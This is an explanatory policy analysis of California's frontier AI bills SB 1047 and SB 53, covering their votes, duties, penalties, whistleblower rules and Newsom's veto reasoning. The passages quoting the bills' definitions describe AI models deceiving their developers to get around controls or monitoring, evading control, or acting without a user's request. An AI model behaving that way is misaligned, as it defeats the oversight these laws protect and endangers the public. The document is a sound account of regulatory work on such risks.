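# What blocked California's SB 1047 and let SB 53 pass

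## The two bills and how to tell which objection decided them

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of the most capable AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both, and the legislature passed both. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them accountable to the state if they failed. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle such risks.

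Opponents of SB 1047 argued that the evidence of danger was thin, that the bill would burden startups and damage open models, that the subject should be left to Congress, and that China would gain. Some observers thought lobbying and political interest mattered more than any of these objections. People who oppose a bill usually give more reasons than they need, so the number of objections is little help in working out which ones had any effect.

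### SB 1047, from introduction to veto

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help write it and campaign for it. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI; Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group; and Economic Security California, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, endorsed the bill from the start.

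The opponents were a mixed group. They included OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby; the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun; and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. (Wiener has since won Pelosi's seat. CBS News, in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026), reported that he beat Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed.)

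A California bill must pass the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly in identical wording. Each house first sends it to committees on its subject. A committee can approve the bill, approve it on condition of amendments, or hold it, which usually kills it. Bills that would cost the state more than a small sum then go to an appropriations committee, which places them on a "suspense file" and decides them all at one hearing with little or no debate, making it easy to weaken or kill a bill at this stage.

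SB 1047 went through this process in both houses. The log on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, shows how resistance grew. No member of a Senate committee voted against the bill. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved it 8–0 and the judiciary committee 9–1. The appropriations committee then approved it 11–3, with amendments that addressed some of industry's complaints. The bill went through ten amended versions in all.

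The Assembly had amended the bill, so it went back to the Senate for a "concurrence" vote, in which the house where the bill began accepts or rejects the other's changes. It reached Newsom on 9 September 2024. His deadline was 30 September, according to Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), and he acted on 29 September.

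A governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. He cannot rewrite it, so he has to seek any changes earlier, through talks with the author, which gives his staff a good deal of informal influence while a bill is still moving. The legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. It has 60 days to do so, not counting joint recesses, under a rule printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly File* (2024). SB 1047 had passed the Senate with enough votes to override a veto, but its Assembly vote was six short of that threshold. The legislature, which had not overridden a governor in more than four decades, let the deadline pass.

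### SB 53, and the votes on both bills

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of academics and other experts, to advise on how the state should regulate. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead it. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the group reported in June, and the bill changed a good deal over the summer. In July, for example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*, described amendments that would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the law Newsom signed does not require them. The log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* shows that the same committee took up the bill again on 11 September, two days before the last vote.

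| Step | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 |
| First Senate vote | 32–1, 21 May 2024 | 37–0, 28 May 2025 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16, 28 August 2024 | 59–7, 12 September 2025 |
| Senate concurrence | 30–9, 29 August 2024 | 29–8, 13 September 2025 |
| Governor | Veto, 29 September 2024 | Signature, 29 September 2025 |

Some early reports give lower totals for the Assembly votes than the official roll calls, probably because some members add their votes after the first count. For SB 1047, the Los Angeles Times reported 41–9 in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), but the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) is 48–16. For SB 53, a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) gave 45–7 and noted that the roll call was not yet available. The California State Assembly's *Assembly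 Journal* (2025) has 59–7.

Sources differ slightly on the final Senate vote on SB 1047. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, gives 29–9. FastDemocracy's log, which cites a page of the Senate's journal, and the Chamber of Commerce's record of the year's votes (CalChamber, 2024) both give 30–9. The 29–8 figure for SB 53 comes from the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

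Seven of the sixteen Assembly members who voted against SB 1047 were Democrats, so the bill had split the majority party. All seven votes against SB 53 came from Republicans. Of the twelve SB 1047 opponents still in the Assembly in September 2025, five voted for SB 53 (the Democrats Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, and the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez), two voted against it, and five did not vote. The roll call does not record why the five supporters switched.

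The Senate's final 29–8 vote on SB 53 deserves less weight as evidence of senators' views on AI. The Senate passed bills on public campaign financing, Bay Area transit funding and workers' rights by the same count that day, so the vote looks like an ordinary party-line split.

The legislature shaped both bills and passed them comfortably in both houses, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Any objection that blocked SB 1047 must therefore have influenced him, either directly or through the people he listened to.

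### Why a state law reaches so far

SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A state's authority over a company comes largely from what the company does there, so a firm in Seattle or Paris that sells to Californians has to follow California's rules for those sales. With most products, the firm could make a separate version for California. Training a separate frontier model for one state would be prohibitively expensive, so a California rule about how a company tests its models in practice applies to the models it sells everywhere.

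A company could leave the California market instead, but few would want to. The state has the world's fourth-largest economy and is home to 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies, according to Governor Newsom's office in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). This is why companies and politicians far from Sacramento took an interest in a state bill. Newsom also had something to lose, since many of the companies the rules would bind employ people and pay taxes in his state.

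### The terms of the dispute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems, which implicitly equates size with power. To determine which models counted, both bills used a compute threshold, a cut-off of 10^26 computing operations used in training. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116 days. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, his office put the cost of such a training run at more than $100 million and described the resulting model as substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

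Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model behaves. Some developers keep these private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are released, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further to change or specialise its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and it raises the awkward legal question of who is responsible if someone else fine-tunes a developer's model and the result does harm. SB 1047 drew a line by cost. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, summarised the bill as aimed at companies that spend $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one.

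Pre-harm enforcement is the state's power to act against a developer before any harm has occurred. A negligence suit normally has to wait for an injury, but SB 1047 as Wiener introduced it would also have let the attorney general act when a developer's negligence posed an "imminent threat to public safety". Supporters saw little point in a law against catastrophes that the state could enforce only after one had happened. But a company could then have faced the state in court over a model that had hurt nobody.

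Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law when Congress overrides the states, expressly or by implication, or when a state rule conflicts with a federal one. An opinion that the federal government should handle a subject does not preempt state law, even if many members of Congress hold it. The distinction matters because opponents of the two bills argued both that federal law would preempt them and that the federal government should handle the subject instead.

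### Four tests for an objection

One can put the same four questions to each objection:

1. Did the decision-maker cite it?
2. Did the bill's text change to meet it?
3. Did the people who pressed it then drop their opposition?
4. Did the outcome change with it?

The reasons Newsom cited for his veto and his signature are the most direct evidence of what decided each bill, but they are also the easiest to fake, because a governor picks reasons he can defend in public. If he vetoed a bill partly to please donors or to protect his own prospects, he would not say so in his message. His silence on an argument he could have made freely, such as one about startups, is therefore some evidence that it didn't decide the matter, but his silence on political interest is almost no evidence against that explanation.

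A change in the text shows that somebody with influence over the bill thought the objection was worth a concession. There are ten amended versions of SB 1047 to compare, followed by SB 53. But one edit can serve several purposes. Cutting a proposed state agency, for example, saves money, pleases people who dislike regulators and removes a target for lawsuits, and the amended text doesn't show which of these was the motive.

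The objectors' behaviour is harder to fake. If a company says it opposes a bill because of one clause, and still opposes it after the bill's author removes that clause, then the clause was either not its real objection or only one of several. A company that moves to neutral or support gives much better evidence that it meant what it said, though it may have moved because it expected the bill to pass anyway and wanted a friendlier hearing on the details. Concessions also do not reliably win votes. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024, but by only 30–9 in August, after amendments had softened it in several respects.

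If an objection applied as strongly to SB 53 as to SB 1047, it was probably not enough to stop a bill on its own, because Newsom signed SB 53. For example, both were state bills, so the complaint that states should stay out of frontier AI applied to each. That complaint could still have contributed to the 2024 veto alongside others that SB 53 later addressed.

An objection that does well on all four questions is a strong candidate for the deciding one, while an objection that Newsom cited but SB 53 did not address is a weak candidate.

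But these are only two cases, and much besides the text changed between them. By the time SB 53 reached Newsom, he had a report from his own experts, and Li and her fellow leaders endorsed the law in the announcement that he had signed it. The report may have persuaded him, or it may have helped him justify something he was already willing to do. Wiener also thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", so Newsom had helped shape the bill he was judging.

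Federal policy also changed between the two bills. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2025, as SB 53 headed to Newsom, MultiState reported in *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) that Congress was again considering a moratorium on state AI rules. The threat of preemption could have made a state law look like wasted effort, but the rollback of federal rules could also have given a Democratic governor a reason to step in. Newsom's office cited federal inaction as a reason for SB 53. But Wiener's office had already complained of a paralysed Congress when it introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, so inaction alone cannot explain why only SB 53 became law.

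With only two bills and so many differences between them, almost anything that changed between 2024 and 2025 could explain the change in outcome. The comparison is therefore better for weakening explanations than for proving them. An objection that applied equally in both years is less likely to have been decisive, though it may still have had force and been outweighed by some other change. The successive drafts of each bill, the later laws of New York and Illinois, and the response to a serious AI incident in 2026 also help, because they show what happened when some of the conditions were different.

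## What SB 1047 and SB 53 required

SB 1047 would have set the precautions a developer had to take, whereas SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, lets the largest developers choose their own and holds them to what they publish. The details below come from the final texts, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

### Which models and which harms

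SB 1047 applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version also counted as a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation, so a model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the bill however capable it was.

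SB 53 replaced the training-cost test with a test of the developer's revenue. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the same compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and the compute total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has the full set of duties. A startup with little revenue could therefore spend billions of its investors' dollars on training and still have fewer duties.

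Under SB 53, only the legislature can change these definitions. The Department of Technology sends it recommendations each year, starting by January 2027. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation listed this reliance on the legislature as a weakness in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), though it noted that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year.

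The two bills also describe disaster differently. SB 1047 listed four kinds of critical harm:

1. a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
2. cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
3. mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
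4. other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", and the fourth item left a court to decide what was comparable. SB 53 has no such catch-all, and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with one of the same weapons; carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Both bills exclude harm from information that people could have found elsewhere, and SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

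### SB 1047: precautions first, then permission to release

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services, and to be able to shut it down. By then, the developer would also have needed a written "safety and security protocol" that explained how it would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for changes other people might later make to the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have published a redacted copy and shown the attorney general the full one on request.

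SB 1047's "kill switch" provision required a developer to be able to stop a model's training and shut down every copy and modified version under its own control. The requirement was narrower than the nickname suggests because it did not cover copies controlled by others, and officials could not shut down a model themselves. The attorney general would have had to ask a court for an order.

A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally beyond those three purposes.

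"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which conduct is judged against what a sensible person in the same position would have done. SB 1047 listed four things for a court to weigh: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was decisive, so a developer could have followed its protocol fully and still lost if the court found the protocol too weak for the danger.

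Once a model was in use, the developer had to give the state a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 1 January 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any "safety incident", which meant an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Theft of the model's weights could qualify, as could a serious failure of the developer's controls or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

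A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each on weapons, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The Government Operations Agency would have written annual updates to the compute thresholds, binding audit rules and guidance on preventing harm, all of which would have needed the board's approval to take effect.

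SB 1047 would have regulated one group besides developers, companies that rent out very large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records, and be able to cut that customer off. SB 53 does not include these requirements.

### SB 53: the developer writes the rules it must keep

The central document in SB 53 is the frontier AI framework, in which each large frontier developer must publish its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The bill prescribes no particular standard for any of these subjects, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out, so a company with a weak approach can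 comply by describing it accurately.

SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the developer promises there to withhold a model that crosses some threshold, releasing that model breaks the law. This is SB 53's main duty to act, and the developer sets its content. The developer can also change that content, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It can therefore loosen a promise if it is willing to defend the change in public. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, while public bodies check the claims and build up knowledge for later laws.

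The law's practical effect depends on the company. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. For them, the main change was that violating their frameworks now carried a penalty.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. A smaller developer's report needs only the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework.

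A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, so the model can pose risks before release. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online portal where the agency now accepts these summaries and incident reports. The public cannot see them.

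Under SB 53, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general an express right to read the unredacted protocol and audit report, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

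SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary by a writer posting as tlevin, one reader thought this rule would push companies to say less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts. tlevin replied that companies must still publish frameworks and risk summaries, so they cannot avoid the subject altogether. That answers the concern for the required documents, but not for informal remarks.

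### Which accidents a developer must report

A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of four things:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

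Only the fourth can happen without anyone suffering harm. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft made a critical harm more likely, but SB 53 would not. This limit mattered in 2026, when the reporting rule did not cover a serious incident.

A frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the committee's reading, a developer that has called the police must still report the incident to Cal OES.

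The report needs to include only the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, objects that state laws of this kind require a report but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES may share them with the governor and legislators, but CalMatters (2025) reported that trade secrets may be redacted from those copies. From 2027, the agency must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary without company names.

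### The two bills side by side

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose: safety plan | Publish a redacted protocol; show the attorney general the full text on request | Large developers publish a framework, with redactions |
| Disclose: each model | Send the attorney general a signed compliance statement within 30 days of first use, then yearly | Publish a transparency report at release; large developers add risk summaries |
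| Disclose: internal use | Same compliance statement | Large developers send Cal OES risk summaries, normally every three months |
| Disclose: incidents | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours, even if no harm has occurred | Tell Cal OES within 15 days; alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Act: before training | Secure the model, adopt the protocol, be able to shut down | No fixed duty |
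| Act: before release | Test, take reasonable care, withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Large developers do what their own frameworks promise |
| Act: outside check | Hire an auditor every year from 2026 | No fixed duty |
| Who enforces | Attorney general; employees can seek a court order over retaliation | Attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation |
| When the state can act | Fines from 2026, after harm or on an imminent threat; court orders for any violation | Fines for any listed violation by a large developer, with or without harm |
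| Largest fine for a developer | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 dropped most of SB 1047's duties to act. A trace of the reasonable-care rule remains in its opening findings, where the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings explain a law's purpose and are not binding. ARI also criticised this gap, arguing that a federal law should require developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

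Some of the duties missing from SB 53 may return. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and a state registry of AI auditors. Two months later, his office announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that his administration recommended going further, with state-set safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Those recommendations are not law. The shutdown proposal would exceed anything in SB 1047 because it would let the state order a shutdown itself.

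SB 53 keeps SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, almost intact. The cluster would give researchers outside the big companies access to large-scale computing, and would preferably be housed at the University of California. Both bills create a 14-member consortium to plan it, and SB 53 makes that plan due by January 2027. In both bills, the scheme starts only if the legislature funds it.

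### What a violation could cost

SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for each later violation at 30%. For a model that cost just over $100 million to train, the bottom of the bill's range, those caps were about $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation whatever the model cost, so the attorney general would have to prove ten violations to reach the first figure and thirty to reach the second.

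The gap between the bills' maximum penalties widens as models cost more to train. For a model that cost $1 billion, SB 1047's limits would have been $100 million and $300 million, while SB 53's is still $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. SB 1047 also let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, on top of the penalty. The committee called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient", which is clearly true for violations that hurt people.

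SB 53 can penalize a harmless violation more heavily than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047's percentage penalties applied only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the developer of the $100 million model forgot to publish its safety document and no such harm or threat resulted, the attorney general could have asked a court to order publication but could not have collected the 10% penalty. Under SB 53, a large developer could owe up to $1 million for the same lapse.

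Both bills provided for state enforcement before harm occurred, although SB 1047 is usually seen as the one that did. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a court order over any violation, which could have included the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. SB 53 lets the attorney general collect modest fines for bad paperwork and broken promises, but does not itself provide the power to seek an order blocking a release.

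Another gap in SB 53's penalty clause is that it applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Who can blow the whistle

Both bills forbid developers to silence or punish people who report safety problems, but they differ on whom they protect. SB 1047 protected employees generally and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers involved in managing the risk of critical harm. SB 53's new protections apply only to a "covered employee", who must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition probably excludes an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger, as well as an outside specialist hired to attack the company's model in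 tests.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second protection matters because California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law, and a dangerous decision may not violate any. Employees outside safety roles keep that general protection, so the product engineer could still safely report that the company had ignored its own framework, but would not have SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

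The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, investigated these provisions in December 2025 and concluded that they cover few employees and mostly protect them only after harm has occurred. The first conclusion is right, but the text does not support the second. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or other harm, but the law uses that list to define which employees are covered, not what they may report. To make a protected report, a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists. Wiener told the outlet that he thought the law protected reports made before or after harm, which is correct on this reading.

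SB 53 protects whistleblowers more than SB 1047 did in some ways, so the same investigation also goes too far in finding it weaker on every measure. SB 1047 protected reports to the attorney general and the state's Labor Commissioner. SB 53 drops the Labor Commissioner but adds federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to fix the problem. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 also requires the developer to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. As under SB 1047, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

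## The governor's stated objection to size thresholds and thin evidence

Newsom explained the veto in a letter to the Senate. He mostly criticized the bill's choice of which models to cover and how little evidence supported that choice. He said little about the specific duties the bill would have imposed.

### The veto message, claim by claim

Newsom's first claim in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by what they could do, a question he called "key to the debate". The claim is half right, because size alone brought a model under the bill, harmless or not, but whether the developer could release it depended on the model's actual risk.

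Newsom next argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This describes the bill accurately, but it is an odd reason for a veto, because the obvious remedy is to cover more models, and in the same sentence Newsom worried about curtailing innovation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, told readers in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* to read the passage twice.

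Newsom's third complaint was that the bill ignored where people used a model. He objected that it didn't consider whether a system handled sensitive data or critical decisions, and that it would apply "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of a large one. He had some record of preferring rules tied to particular uses. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), issued the same day as the veto, listed 17 AI bills he had signed that month, including laws on election deepfakes, digital replicas of performers and health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions.

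Rules of that kind suit harms that depend on the setting, such as an unfair insurance decision, but they are less suited to SB 1047's critical harms, because a person who wants help with a weapon can ask a general-purpose assistant sold for office work. Mowshowitz argued that nobody can enforce limits on use against users, let alone against the systems themselves, so the rules have to apply when the developer builds the model. His argument seems right for misuse by the public but less convincing for a model that an operator has put in charge of a power grid, where the setting accounts for much of the danger.

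Newsom also wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology. He didn't mention SB 1047's yearly reset of the compute threshold, but that reset could change only the number. If compute stopped being a useful measure, the legislature would have had to replace it.

His last complaint was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what models can do and how fast that is changing. Much of the evidence legislators had in 2024 consisted of warnings from experts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), for example, opened with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies about risks up to and including human extinction. As far as anyone outside the companies knew, the models the bill covered did not yet exist. Even five months after the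 veto, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) found no known model trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 therefore set detailed duties for a class of models that no outsider had examined. Its supporters could reply that safeguards need to be in place before such models are built.

Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

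In his veto message, Newsom refers to innovation in general but doesn't mention open source, China, startups, audits or the shutdown requirement. He could have cited any of these without embarrassment, so their absence is some evidence that they didn't decide the matter.

### How well compute tracks danger

Compute thresholds rely on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Even if that tendency holds, compute is only a rough guide to capability, and capability is only a rough guide to risk, which is what legislators care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which favours using compute thresholds, still calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk.

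Evidence published after the veto strengthened Newsom's case on this point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), produced by the working group Newsom convened, described several ways in which training compute was becoming less informative. Reaching a given level of performance took less compute than before. Developers were also getting better results by having models do more computation while answering a question, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. And developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), which makes it hard to say how much compute to attribute to the small model.

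SB 53's definition of a frontier model appears to exclude R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Bommasani and colleagues listed R1 among the frontier models of the day, and so did the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in its September 2025 analysis of the bill. But the definition covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and R1 was already public when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found no known model above that threshold.

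A fixed threshold can also become too broad over time. Bommasani and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that only the most advanced models cross today will soon cover models well behind the frontier.

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults but reply that nothing better is available early enough. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) grants that regulating by capability would be more direct, but notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. That is too late for a rule to protect the model from theft during training. A developer can estimate compute when it draws up its budget. The paper adds that few companies can afford frontier training runs, and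 that they attempt one only once or twice a year, so the threshold exempts almost everyone else.

On this view, compute should work as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler discuss that use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), along with possible replacements such as capability tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues more explicitly that a compute threshold may trigger scrutiny and some precautions but should not be used directly in high-stakes decisions. SB 1047 came fairly close to this. Crossing the threshold would not have barred a release, which depended on the developer's assessment of risk, but it would have brought audits and legal exposure.

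Supporters also argued that new dangers would appear first in the largest models. By June 2025 there was some evidence for this, in warnings that all came from leading developers. Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI rated its models a medium risk for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy, that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them, and that a Google model had reached the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists in one comparison.

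But OpenAI published its ratings in February 2025, when no known model had crossed 10^26 operations. Supporters seem to have been right about which companies would encounter the new dangers first, but that threshold was a poor way to identify the models, as Newsom had argued.

### What the working group concluded

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help produce the analysis he had found missing. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing of the group's report. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and issued the final version on 17 June. Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, was one of the draft's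 reviewers. The group took no position on any bill.

Bommasani and colleagues relayed to Newsom an international expert panel's finding that AI capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with partial evidence for all three, and did not forecast which would happen. They also took a broader view of evidence than many opponents of regulation. They argued that policymakers can rely on theory, simulation and the history of other industries as well as on harm that has already happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive.

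Their answer to thin evidence was to adopt rules that produce more evidence. If companies know more than the state about how dangerous frontier models are, the state can require them to share what they know. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 therefore became an argument for a different kind of law, one that requires disclosure.

The group called its approach "trust but verify", which meant relying on developers' expertise about their own models while letting outsiders check their claims. The report drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had understood the dangers of their products better than the public did and had misrepresented them, though the group said it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. It also cited a 2024 index that gave 14 AI developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects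 on the world.

The group thought disclosure alone was not enough for verification, because a developer can reveal only what it has found out. Outside assessors bring more people, a wider range of backgrounds and independence from the company. Many researchers were reluctant to do this work because companies' terms of service often let the companies ban or sue people who probed their models for flaws. The group therefore discussed a legal "safe harbor" for good-faith testing. SB 53 contains no such protection, and late amendments removed the audits that the report's reasoning supported.

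SB 53 follows the report more closely on incidents. Bommasani and colleagues proposed requiring developers to report them and allowing users to. They advised starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it with experience, because other reporting systems had collected so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find. SB 53 adopts both ideas but leaves any widening of the list to the legislature. The group had suggested that the responsible agency might have that power.

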